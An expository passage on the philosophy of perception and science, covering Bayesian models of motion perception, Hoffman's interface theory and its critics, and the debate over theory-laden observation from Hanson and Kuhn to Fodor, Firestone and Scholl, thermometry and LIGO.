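Here P(x | w) is the probability that the scene w would produce the image x, and P(w) is the prior probability of the scene. If a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below would produce the same image, P(x | w) is the same for both, but P(w) is higher for the bump because light from below is rarer.

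For a quantity such as speed, the rule often reduces to a weighted average. Suppose that the prior and the noise in the measurement both follow bell curves. The prior has mean μ and standard deviation σₚ (a measure of its spread), and the noise has standard deviation σₘ. The best estimate after a measurement m is then:

estimate = k × m + (1 − k) × μ, where k = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

The noisier the measurement, the smaller k becomes, and the closer the estimate moves to the prior mean.

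Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson applied this idea to motion in 2002, in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*. Psychologists already knew that a moving pattern looks slower at low contrast, when its light and dark parts differ little. Weiss and his colleagues proposed that the visual system treats slow motion as more common than fast motion, and relies more on this assumption when contrast is low.

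Suppose the prior centres on a speed of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, where rightward motion is positive and leftward motion is negative. The eye measures a speed of 6. At high contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so k is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the estimate is 4.8. At low contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, so k is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the estimate is 1.2.

Such an estimator makes systematic errors. If an object moves at 6, its measurements at low contrast will average 6 but the estimates will average 1.2, however often the person looks. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 4.9, which is worse than the 4 that would come from taking each measurement as the estimate. For an object at rest, using the prior reduces the typical error from 4 to 0.8. Slow objects are far more common than fast ones under this prior, so the typical error over all objects is about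 1.8. Across all the occasions when the measurement at low contrast is 6, the true speeds average 1.2. The estimates are therefore right on average over objects whose speeds follow the prior, although they are wrong on average for any particular speed except zero.

Accurate perception depends on a prior that fits the surroundings. A bias towards perceiving slow speeds could be dangerous on a motorway. Robert Snowden and colleagues reported in 1998 that people in a driving simulator drove faster as the scene became foggier, as we would expect if they underestimated their speed. But in 2012 Paolo Pretto and colleagues simulated fog that thickened with distance, as real fog does, and their drivers slowed down.

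The best argument for the Bayesian account of motion is that it explains a lot with one assumption, a preference for slow speeds. Weiss and his colleagues also used it to explain why a thin, faint rhombus moving sideways seems to move diagonally, and why a fat one doesn't. Earlier theorists had needed separate mechanisms to explain this. But Peter Thompson and colleagues found in 2006 that low contrast can make fast patterns look faster, which a preference for slow speeds doesn't predict by itself. Critics of Bayesian models also complain that researchers can choose a prior after seeing the data, so a good fit is the strongest evidence when someone has measured the prior independently.

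### Predictive processing

The Bayesian account describes what perception computes, and predictive processing is a proposal about how neurons compute it. According to this theory, higher areas of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower areas. The lower areas send back only the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the actual signal, and the higher areas adjust their predictions to reduce it. The brain gives more weight to errors from signals that it treats as reliable, and this weight plays the same role as k in the speed example.

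In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a computer model of this kind and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units came to behave like certain cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a short line but barely respond to a longer one. In natural scenes a line usually continues, so a long line is easier to predict and produces less error. The theory could also explain why so many nerve fibres run from higher visual areas back to lower ones.

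Researchers dispute whether the brain works this way. Neurons often respond less to expected stimuli, as the theory predicts, but they also respond less to any stimulus that has just occurred. Many experiments use a repeated stimulus as the expected one, so the weaker response may be due to repetition. In a 2024 preprint, Jacob Westerberg and colleagues separated the two effects in mice and monkeys. They found that stimuli that broke a learned sequence produced error-like responses mainly in higher areas, and little in the early sensory areas where the theory also predicts them. Signals from higher to lower areas aren't decisive evidence either, because other theories include them too. In Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, for example, expectations strengthen the input that matches them, whereas in predictive processing they cancel it. The evidence that percepts depend on background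 assumptions is much better than the evidence for this mechanism.

### The interface theory

As Prakash and colleagues point out, the standard Bayesian account assumes that the visual system chooses between kinds of scene that the world actually contains. It allows for mistakes about which object is where, but not for the possibility that there are no objects in space at all. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and one of Prakash's co-authors, takes this possibility seriously and argues that our senses evolved in a way that hides reality from us.

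His argument starts from the fact that natural selection rewards accurate perception only if it improves fitness, an organism's success in surviving and reproducing. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog could have just two percepts, it would do badly with one for "less salty" and one for "more salty", since each would cover both good and bad pools. It would do better with one percept for the middle of the range and another for both extremes, although very fresh and very salty pools would then look the same.

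Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file is neither, and the icon is useful because it hides the circuits underneath. He thinks space, time and physical objects likewise belong to the human interface and need not resemble anything in reality. In his answer to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he advised people to take their perceptions seriously enough to avoid cliffs and snakes, but not to take them literally.

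Prakash and colleagues support this view with their "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem. It compares two strategies for organisms that receive the same sensory signals and know the same priors and payoffs. With the Truth strategy, an organism finds the most probable state of the world behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state has the highest payoff. With the Fitness-only strategy, it calculates each signal's average payoff over all the states that could have produced it and chooses the signal with the highest average.

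Their example has three foods and two signals:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Fitness payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, signal 1 most probably comes from food B and signal 2 from food C. The Truth organism prefers B to C, so it chooses signal 1 and gets an average payoff of 5. But one in five foods that give signal 2 is the very nutritious food A, which raises that signal's average payoff to 6.6. The Fitness-only organism chooses signal 2 and, in the long run, drives the Truth organism to extinction.

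According to the theorem, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth across all possible payoff functions and priors is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible percepts. This lower bound is 1/3 for four percepts and about 98% for a hundred.

The example shows that betting on the single most probable state can be a mistake. Representing the world can still be useful, because the Fitness-only organism also needs to know how probable each food is, given the signal. The Truth organism loses because it keeps only its best guess from this information. An organism that estimated the state of the world, kept track of its uncertainty and then chose the highest expected payoff would make the same choices as the Fitness-only organism. Prakash and colleagues say they gave both strategies the same Bayesian framework so that the two could compete on equal terms, but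 that they themselves reject the idea that perception is inference about an objective world. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), therefore presents the result as a consequence of taking that idea as a starting point.

The proof's other important assumption is that "all" includes payoffs that vary arbitrarily from one state of the world to the next. If payoffs change smoothly and each percept covers a narrow range of states, the most probable state has about the same payoff as the average for the range, so the two strategies rarely differ by much.

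Prakash, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, also count every payoff function equally. They prove that as the number of states grows, the share of payoff functions that preserve a structure in the world, such as an order from less to more, approaches zero. With 11 quantities and 11 possible payoffs, only about 1 function in 400,000 never changes direction. They defend equal counting as the only unbiased method and doubt that anyone could justify another. Berke and colleagues offer a reason to depart from it. They argue that if similar quantities had unrelated payoffs, perceiving the quantity would be useless, and no sense for it would evolve. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* responds to a related objection, that many payoff functions nearly preserve the world's structure, by pointing out that these functions also nearly preserve countless structures the world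 doesn't have. Smooth payoffs are therefore not enough to guarantee accuracy, and something else has to favour the structure that is really there.

### Many tasks and changing surroundings

One candidate is the variety of things an animal has to do. The psychologist Barton Anderson made an early version of this point in 2015. An animal needs some salt, but not too much. If its percepts tracked only the payoff, too little and too much would seem the same, and the animal would know that something was wrong but not whether to look for more salt or less. Anderson argued that to correct an imbalance, it needs a percept that rises steadily with the amount of salt.

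Hoffman and his colleagues replied that an animal can try various actions and repeat those that raise its payoff, without representing the amount of salt. They also cited megapodes, birds that live independently from the day they hatch and so don't have to learn how to keep themselves in balance. The first reply shows that Anderson was wrong if he meant that an animal must perceive the amount of salt. But trial and error takes time, and some errors are fatal, so an animal that perceives whether it has too much or too little salt may still have an advantage. The megapodes show that a chick can inherit a working perceptual system, but not whether that system tracks salt or payoffs.

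Berke and colleagues tested the effect of multiple tasks with the kind of evolutionary simulation that Hoffman's group had used. Their world contained 11 resources, ordered from 1 to 11, and each agent saw every resource as either red or green. They counted a perceptual system as veridical if it divided the scale at a single point, so that, for example, 1 to 5 looked red and 6 to 11 looked green. A system that gave both ends of the scale one colour and the middle the other was non-veridical.

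Each simulation began with 1,000 agents with random colour schemes, so about 99% of the schemes were non-veridical. In each generation the agents made 100 choices, each from 2 to 11 resources. An agent always knew which payoff function applied, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff and took a resource of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's colour scheme with occasional mutations. The researchers varied the number of tasks, each with its own payoff function, and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks.

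With one task, a non-veridical system was the most common at the end of 92% of the simulations, much as Hoffman's group had found. Veridical systems won in 12% of runs with five tasks, in most runs with 200, and in 97% with 2,000. They could win even with two tasks if the tasks differed sharply. When the two payoff functions overlapped by about half, veridical systems won 91% of the time, and when the overlap was only about a tenth, they always won.

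This is because an agent can't change its colour scheme from task to task. The frog in the earlier example may also eat fly larvae that thrive in fresh water, and a percept that groups fresh pools with very salty ones is useless for finding the larvae. Hoffman could answer that the interface changes with the animal's goals. Berke and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and they say their conclusion depends on this assumption. Psychologists still argue about whether goals and beliefs can alter percepts.

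Percepts in these simulations also count as "veridical" even if they only split an ordered scale in two, which preserves some of the order and nothing else. The programmers built that scale into the simulated world, so the simulations can't show whether the real world contains space, time or objects. They do show that selection for fitness alone can produce percepts that follow the structure of a world, which Hoffman's argument makes seem almost impossible.

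Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint that cites work from 2025, gives a mathematical account of when this happens. Suppose that f(w) is the payoff of world state w on some task. The distance between two states is the average, over all the tasks an organism faces, of the squared difference in their payoffs:

distance(w₁, w₂) = average of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

A fresh pool and a very salty pool might be equally bad for frogs' eggs but score 9 and 1 for food. If the frog only lays eggs, the distance between the pools is zero, and it loses nothing by seeing them as identical. If it lays eggs and feeds equally often, the distance is (0 + 64)/2 = 32, and confusing the pools can greatly reduce its fitness. Dalla Riva proves that, given enough distinct percepts, selection favours systems that separate every pair of states with a distance above zero, though differences that matter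 for none of the animal's tasks can disappear. He calls this ecological veridicality, and treats the Fitness Beats Truth theorem as the special case of a single task.

His own simulations suggest that Berke's result has limits. He gave agents 11 percepts for 11 states, so they could in principle distinguish every state. When the tasks separated the states' payoffs widely, about 65% of agents evolved to distinguish them all. Almost none did in several other sets of tasks, including some that used the same family of payoff curves as Berke and colleagues. This was because confusing two states with nearly equal payoffs reduced fitness so little that mutation outweighed selection. Varied tasks therefore favour accurate perception of differences that greatly affect payoffs, but an animal may still fail to perceive smaller ones.

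Changes in the environment can also favour accuracy. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) imagine sparrows that feed on worms. If the worms evolve to be smaller, a sparrow whose perception is tuned to the old payoffs will keep acting as if the same number of worms were enough, and selection may take generations to retune the birds' senses. A sparrow that perceives the size of worms can move at once to a place with bigger ones. In their model, payoff-tuned perception does better in a constant environment and partly accurate perception does better in a changing one. Prakash and colleagues had argued that their theorem still holds under such changes, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoffs. But the theorem also assumes that the organism knows those payoffs, and the payoff-tuned sparrow doesn't know the new ones.

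### What a percept represents

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects to the theory on different grounds, arguing that nobody can say whether a percept is accurate without first saying what it represents. Hoffman's group points to male jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles because the bottles are brown, glossy and dimpled like the females. The beetle's percept is false if it represents a female, but true if it represents something brown, glossy and dimpled, in which case the beetle's mistake is in how it acts on the percept.

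Cohen makes the same point about the simulations. In one of them, robots collect drink cans from the squares of a grid. The payoff is highest for a square with five cans and falls to zero for none or ten. After 500 generations, the robots saw high-payoff squares in one colour and low-payoff squares in another. Hoffman's group concluded that non-veridical perception had won. Cohen replied that the winning robots accurately perceived payoffs, so the simulation compared two kinds of accurate perception.

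In *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, a 2019 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Hoffman answered that payoffs are not objective features of the world, since they would cease to exist if the organism did. Cohen replied in the comments that having a hand also depends on an organism existing, yet he can see his hand. Hoffman also argued that we don't need to know what percepts represent to find out whether they preserve the structure of the world. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* compares this to an error-correcting code, which lets a computer detect that a message has been corrupted without interpreting it. Cohen answered that somebody still has to decide which differences count. A square with four cans and a square with six have the same payoff, so seeing them as the same is an error if the percept is about cans, but correct if it is about payoffs.

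Cohen also denied that accurate perception has to preserve structure in the way Hoffman requires. Colour vision doesn't preserve every difference between lights, since some physically different lights, called metamers, look the same. People also can't see very small differences in size, but Cohen presumed that few defenders of accurate perception would conclude that people never see how big things are.

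Cohen is right that the simulations can't by themselves show that percepts are false, but his point doesn't establish as much as realists want. If human percepts accurately represented only payoffs, people would be right about what is good for them but could still be wrong about the shapes and positions of things. To rule that out, realists need something like the arguments from varied tasks and changing surroundings.

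### Whether the theory undermines its own evidence

Biologists learned about evolution by observing fossils, animals and DNA. If these are only icons, it seems that Hoffman has used the theory of evolution to discredit the evidence for it. Two readers of Leiter Reports made this objection, and a commentary from the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, calls the position self-contradictory. It also accuses Hoffman and his co-authors of solipsism, the view that nothing can be known to exist except one's own mind. This accusation is unfair, since their models include an objective world and they doubt only that it resembles our percepts.

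*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that the argument needs only variation, selection and retention, the abstract core of evolution. Some theorists apply this "Universal Darwinism" to languages and works of art as well as to organisms, and it does not assume that DNA or physical bodies exist. This removes the outright contradiction. But the abstract process applies to reality only if something in reality varies, competes and leaves copies, and our only evidence that anything does comes from observing organisms. One of the two readers, Pendaran Roberts, added that natural selection should have shaped our mathematical and logical abilities just as it shaped our senses, in which case we have no reason to trust the theorem. Hoffman has suggested that selection may favour accurate mathematics. He would then have to explain why selection favours accuracy in mathematics but not in vision.

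Hoffman and his colleagues also cite experiments on entangled particles, which they say confirm their theory's prediction that no object has definite physical properties, such as position, when nobody observes it. Those experiments rule out theories in which particles have definite properties before they are measured and nothing can influence anything else faster than light. They don't rule out Bohmian mechanics, which gives every particle a definite position at all times but allows faster-than-light influences. The experimenters also relied on reading instruments, which Hoffman's view treats as icons, like any other object we perceive.

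In the standard picture, organisms live in a world of physical objects and evolved by natural selection. Hoffman's argument avoids refuting itself if he uses this picture only to show that it conflicts with itself. If the picture implied that organisms' percepts almost certainly misrepresent the world, realists would have a serious problem, whatever Hoffman believed. But this would not support his claim that space, time and objects are icons, because it would give no information about what lies behind the percepts. The argument would also work only if actual animals resembled the agents in his models, which have a single task, fixed payoffs and no use for anything else. Biologists can find out whether they do only by observing animals.

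## How beliefs and background theories enter observation

The visual system relies on assumptions about the world, such as that light usually comes from above. Nearly everyone shares these assumptions, so they can't explain why one scientist would observe something that another doesn't. Scientists do disagree about theories, so their theories might explain such a difference. If a theory shaped what its supporters observed, they might never notice that it was false.

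Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when the observation, or its use as evidence, depends on theoretical assumptions. A theory can direct a scientist's attention, change how things look, supply the words for reporting them, or supply the assumptions that make a reading count as evidence. Much of the older literature uses "see" for all four, although they differ in how much harm they can do and how easily scientists can correct it.

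### Hanson and Kuhn

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. The same image forms in their eyes, but Tycho thinks the Sun circles the Earth and Kepler thinks the Earth turns. Hanson held that in an important sense they don't see the same thing, because Tycho sees the Sun climb above a fixed horizon and Kepler sees the horizon roll away from a fixed Sun. He thought it "too easy" to say that they make the same observation and then interpret it differently.

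Thomas Kuhn went further in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Psychological experiments made him suspect that "something like a paradigm is prerequisite to perception itself". A paradigm is the set of theories, methods and model problems that a scientific community shares. He thought that when Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier examined the same gas, Lavoisier saw oxygen and Priestley saw air from which a substance called phlogiston had been removed. He compared a change of paradigm to seeing a rabbit in a drawing that had looked like a duck.

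Hanson's example is less threatening than it sounds. Tycho and Kepler differ in what they recognise the sunrise as, but they could still agree on the minute when the Sun's edge cleared the horizon, which a theory of the heavens has to predict correctly. Kuhn's claim is more serious if it means that the two sides could not agree even on such details.

### What scientists attend to

Kuhn also argued that a paradigm determines which details scientists notice. If an Aristotelian physicist and Galileo had watched the same pendulum, the Aristotelian would have seen a stone falling with difficulty, and would have measured its weight, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would have measured the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) treats this as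 a thought experiment, because no records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments exist.

It also describes the real case of the physicist Arthur Worthington, who in 1875 began studying the splashes that drops make when they hit a hard surface. He lit each splash with a flash and drew what he remembered, and his drawings showed neat, symmetrical rays. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that the splashes were irregular. He then looked back at his old drawings and found that he had drawn some lopsided splashes too, but had dismissed them as accidents.

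Scientists can often correct such oversights if they have kept the records. In 1978 the astronomer James Christy noticed a fuzzy bulge on some photographs of Pluto. According to Brewer and Lambert's *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, he then found it on older photographs, many of which he had already examined closely to calculate Pluto's orbit. The bulge was Pluto's moon Charon, and the old photographs helped him work out its orbit.

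A researcher's assumptions can affect which data are collected, and nobody can go back to data that were never collected. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd describes a researcher who studied orgasm in female stumptail macaques and set his equipment to start recording when the male's heart rate rose. Most of the females' orgasms occurred during sex with other females. When Lloyd pointed this out, he said he knew, but was interested only in the "important" ones. He assumed that female sexuality mattered only for reproduction, and his equipment, set up this way, could not have produced evidence against that assumption.

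### The playing-card experiment

Kuhn's favourite evidence that expectations affect seeing itself was an experiment by two Harvard psychologists, Bruner and Postman. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), they showed 28 students playing cards for fractions of a second. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which were trick cards with the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30 milliseconds, and so on up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. Bruner and Postman had to paint the trick cards themselves, and because their red was slightly muddy, they repainted the normal red cards to match.

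On average, the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed with about 10% of the trick cards at a full second. They got much faster with experience, needing 360 milliseconds for their first trick card, 230 after they had met one, and 84 after two or three. These figures can't all be ordinary averages, because every student had a first trick card, so the overall average would have to be at least about 190, not 114. Bruner and Postman don't explain the discrepancy.

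They sorted the reactions into four kinds. In a "dominance" reaction, which 27 of the 28 students had at some point, the student reported a normal card, for example calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in succession. In a "compromise", the student reported a colour somewhere between the real one and the expected one. Half of the students did this with red spades and clubs, which they described as purple, brown or "black in red light", but only 15% did it with normal red cards in the same paint. Sixteen students had moments of "disruption", when they lost track of what they were looking at. One said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" The fourth reaction was to recognise the card correctly.

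The dominance reactions are weak evidence that the cards looked normal, because a student who glimpses a heart shape and has to name a card will reasonably say it was red. The compromises are better evidence, since it is hard to see why anyone would guess purple. Horner and Tung (2011), in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*, re-examined the experiment and found results that did not fit the idea that people resist seeing incongruous things. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed and records no other attempt (*ON THE PERCEPTION OF INCONGRUITY*).

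Even if we accept the original results, they give only limited support to Kuhn. Most of the students recognized most of the trick cards within a second, though no one had told them such cards existed, and scientists can usually look for longer.

### Fodor against Churchland

In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that Hanson and Kuhn had drawn the wrong lesson from psychology. He built his case on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line whose arrowheads are reversed so that they open outwards. According to a common explanation, the visual system treats the first figure as a corner jutting towards the viewer and the second as a corner receding. Because the two lines make images of the same size, the one treated as farther away looks longer. So perception seems to draw on background knowledge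 about corners and distance.

Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Fodor asked why this knowledge has no effect. He concluded that philosophers had confused the question of whether perception involves inference with the question of whether that inference can use everything the perceiver believes. He agreed that perception involves inference, but the illusion suggests that the inference can't use all of the perceiver's beliefs. He proposed that perception depends on modules, mental mechanisms that make inferences from a small, fixed set of assumptions and have no access to the person's other beliefs. Those assumptions might include something about corners, but he thought they probably did not include physics. Modules would also be useful, because an animal that saw only what it expected would sometimes overlook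 a predator.

If Fodor is right, two scientists with opposed theories can look at the same dial and see the same thing. He thought this explained why scientists so often agree, and why they can see that a prediction has failed even when they wanted it to succeed.

One of Fodor's targets was the Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland, who had argued in 1979 that people could learn to perceive the world in terms of modern physics. Churchland thought that children with the right education would feel the energy of objects' molecules decreasing in the evening, rather than feeling the objects grow cooler. Fodor doubted that learning physics would change how anything looked or felt.

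Churchland replied in 1988 that perception is much more flexible than Fodor allowed. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down learn to get around in it after days or weeks, and people can make an ambiguous figure switch from duck to rabbit by changing their assumptions about it. He added that modules would not make observation neutral anyway, because if everyone's visual system contained the same fixed assumptions, everyone would share the same bias. Fodor answered that people should be expected to adapt to lenses, since a growing animal has to keep readjusting the link between sight and movement. This adjustment comes from weeks of moving around, and nobody can produce it by adopting a new theory.

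Churchland seems right about shared bias, but this doesn't show that Kuhn was right. Although a shared bias can make everyone wrong, as the last section discussed, it doesn't prevent supporters of rival theories from agreeing on what they see.

Fodor left open whether long experience can alter the modules. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues reported that the Müller-Lyer illusion was much weaker in some societies than in others, and in 2006 Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich argued that growing up among square corners strengthens it. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed this in 2025, pointing out that several other animals also experience the illusion, as do children who gained their sight through surgery only days before the test. Even if McCauley and Henrich are right, an effect that develops over the course of childhood is very different from one that follows from accepting a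 theory.

Fodor's claim about neutral observation is also limited to how things look. He conceded that people use everything they know to decide how things are. His account would count "red", but not "proton", as an observational word. Physicists who agree about the colour of a light on a detector may still disagree about whether a proton set it off.

### Firestone and Scholl's objections to the experiments

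Psychologists have often reported that beliefs, moods and desires change what people see. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 with such results. According to these papers, hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, desirable objects look closer, and the world looks darker to people who have thought about their own misdeeds. Firestone and Scholl argued that none of these studies gives compelling evidence that thinking changes what people see.

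In one experiment, people recalled something ethical or unethical that they had done and then rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Those who had recalled an unethical act gave lower ratings. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but replaced the numbers with a row of grey patches, and asked people to choose the patch that matched the room. If guilt makes everything look darker, it should darken the patches as well as the room, so both groups should choose the same patch on average. But people who had recalled an unethical act still chose a darker patch, so the effect could not be due to how the room looked.

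The underlying mistake is called the El Greco fallacy. Some people once explained the stretched figures in El Greco's paintings by supposing that an eye defect stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so he would have had to paint normal proportions to make the painting match his model.

Other results fail for different reasons. People may report a judgement rather than an appearance, guess what the experimenter wants, or respond to differences between the images that are unrelated to their meaning. They may also attend to different parts of a scene, or find some things easier to remember. The backpack effect disappeared when Frank Durgin and colleagues told people that the backpack held equipment for monitoring their muscles. Many of those who weren't told this had worked out that the experimenters expected the hill to seem steeper.

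Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017), in *Perception, As You Make It*, objected that Firestone and Scholl treat vision as if it worked without context. The psychologist Gary Lupyan thought it wrong to dismiss effects as "just attention", since directing attention may be one of the main ways knowledge affects seeing. Firestone and Scholl answered that attending, like turning one's head, changes what goes into the visual system, whatever the person's reason for doing it. For example, people can make a drawing of a wire cube flip by attending to a different corner, which may explain the switching figures that Churchland relied on.

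The counterexample that is hardest to explain away concerns the colours of familiar objects. In 2006 Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it was grey, and people made it slightly blue, as if a grey banana looked faintly yellow to them. Firestone and Scholl asked readers to check whether a grey banana looked yellow. In 2019 J. J. Valenti and Firestone tested whether knowledge tints objects in this way by showing people three objects and asking which was the odd one out in colour. People's answers matched the real colours, not the colours they should have seen if knowledge had tinted the objects.

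Firestone and Scholl make the stronger case about most of these experiments, although the general claim that thought never affects seeing is harder to defend than criticism of particular studies. Even if a researcher's expectations don't distort her vision, they can make her records just as wrong by distorting her judgement, her memory or her willingness to report a result.

### Weak signals

Brewer and Lambert looked at laboratory experiments and the history of science. They concluded that Fodor was right about the Müller-Lyer illusion but wrong to think that theories never influence perception. In one experiment they cite, people saw an ambiguous drawing that could be a rat or a man, and those who had just looked at pictures of other animals mostly saw the rat. In another, by Richard Gunstone and Richard White, first-year university students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall.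 Those who expected the iron ball to land first were more likely to report that it had.

In each of these cases the evidence was ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge. Brewer and Lambert argue that theory strongly influences observation only under such conditions, and that a clear signal usually overrides it. No theory will make a needle pointing to 10 appear to point to 3. Tycho saw a bright new star in 1572, although Aristotle's followers had taught him that the heavens never change.

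Early drawings of Saturn are an example from astronomy. Galileo, who had just discovered Jupiter's moons, drew Saturn with a companion on each side, and for about 50 years other astronomers drew it with moons or handles but never with a ring. Belief may have played a part, but so did poor telescopes, which make a ring look like two blobs. When a signal is weak, it can be hard to tell how much of an error comes from the observer's theory and how much from the instrument.

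Brewer and Lambert suspect that theories cause more bias after an observation than during it. In a study by Brewer and Clark Chinn, one group read a passage arguing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, and another read that they were cold-blooded. People then found the same piece of data more believable if it agreed with what they had read.

### The words for what someone sees

A doctor looking at a feverish child could report red spots, symptoms of measles or a case of measles. Each description commits her to more theory than the one before, and a colleague who doubts the diagnosis can ask her to go back to describing the spots. In the first half of the twentieth century, philosophers known as logical empiricists hoped to find a theory-free language for such reports. They never did, and most philosophers have stopped looking for one.

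Scientists rarely need a description free of all theory, because two people who disagree about a theory only need a description they both accept. Priestley taught Lavoisier a way to test the quality of air. The tester puts a sample over water in a graduated tube, adds nitric oxide and measures how far the water level changes. Priestley thought the change showed how much phlogiston the air contained, and Lavoisier came to think it showed the amount of oxygen, but both reported the same water levels.

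### What a thermometer reading assumes

When someone reads 39 °C on a mercury thermometer, they see the end of a silver column next to a mark. To conclude that a patient has a fever, they must assume that mercury expands steadily as it warms, that the glass hardly changes, that the maker put the marks in the right places and that the thermometer stayed under the tongue for long enough. If one of these assumptions were badly wrong, the reading would mislead them, even if they had never thought about it. Every instrument depends on such assumptions, so a surprising reading may be due to a false assumption rather than an error in the theory under test.

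The scientists who first established that mercury expands steadily could not simply compare its volume with the true temperature, because that requires a thermometer that already works. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they got around this circularity.

People first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments had no numbers and showed only that one thing was hotter than another. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch, and could then use them to correct it, as in Locke's example of the lukewarm water.

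To put a numerical scale on thermometers, scientists needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was an imperfect choice because its temperature can vary. An eighteenth-century thermometer by George Adams has one mark at 204 °F, where water begins to boil, and another at 212 °F, where it boils vehemently. Jean-André De Luc found that water without dissolved air could reach 112 °C before it boiled. In 1777, a Royal Society committee recommended that makers place the thermometer in the steam, which turned out to have a much steadier temperature than the water.

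Thermometers with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 °C because their makers set them that way, but they disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between them without relying on any theory of heat. A thing can have only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault varied the density of the air, so he adopted those.

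Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because all air thermometers could share the same error. But Regnault's test could eliminate bad instruments without a perfect one to compare them with. In the 1850s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and air thermometers needed only small corrections to match his definition. In this process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, scientists adopt a standard they can't fully justify, use it to develop a better one, and use that to correct the first.

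### Data and phenomena

If a chemist uses a good thermometer to measure the melting point of 16 samples of lead, the readings will be scattered around 327.5 °C because of impurities, draughts and small errors in reading the scale. No theory of metals predicts those 16 numbers. In 1988 the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward used such examples to distinguish data, the records that an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable facts that scientists infer from the data. The melting point of lead is a phenomenon, which a theory of metals should explain.

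To get from data to phenomena, scientists have to work out what else affected the data. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical signals in nerves, his records also depended on where the electrodes were placed, the slow decay of the nerve, and the heavy footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the stairs outside. Katz could recognise the footsteps easily, but other disturbances are harder to spot.

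Statistics can remove only some of the errors. If the 16 readings have a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees and their errors are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.4/√16, or 0.1 degrees. But if the thermometer always reads one degree too high, the average will be one degree too high no matter how many samples the chemist melts. She has to know something about thermometers to find that kind of error.

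The distinction also explains how evidence collected because of a theory can remain useful after the theory is abandoned. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses on clay tablets to foretell the future. Geophysicists now use those records to study how the Earth's rotation has slowed.

### Testing a theory without assuming it

A theory-laden observation can still test a theory if the observation depends on a different, independent one. If every observation depends on theory, scientists may seem to be assuming the theories they test. The philosopher Peter Kosso answered this worry in the late 1980s by asking which theories an observation depends on. An astronomer who measures a planet's position through a telescope, for example, relies on optics. If the measurement tests a theory of planetary orbits, and the evidence for optics doesn't come from that theory, the test isn't circular, because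 optics doesn't favour one orbit over another.

Scientists can't always meet this condition. LIGO, a pair of American detectors, registers gravitational waves from colliding black holes, and physicists find and interpret many of these signals using models based on Einstein's general theory of relativity. It would be circular to infer the masses of the black holes from these models and then treat the good fit as proof that the models are right. The philosopher Jamee Elder describes how physicists still test the models for errors. They subtract the predicted signal from the data and check whether anything but noise remains. They also estimate the masses separately from the early, low-frequency part of the signal and from the later, high-frequency part. If relativity described such collisions badly, the two estimates could disagree.

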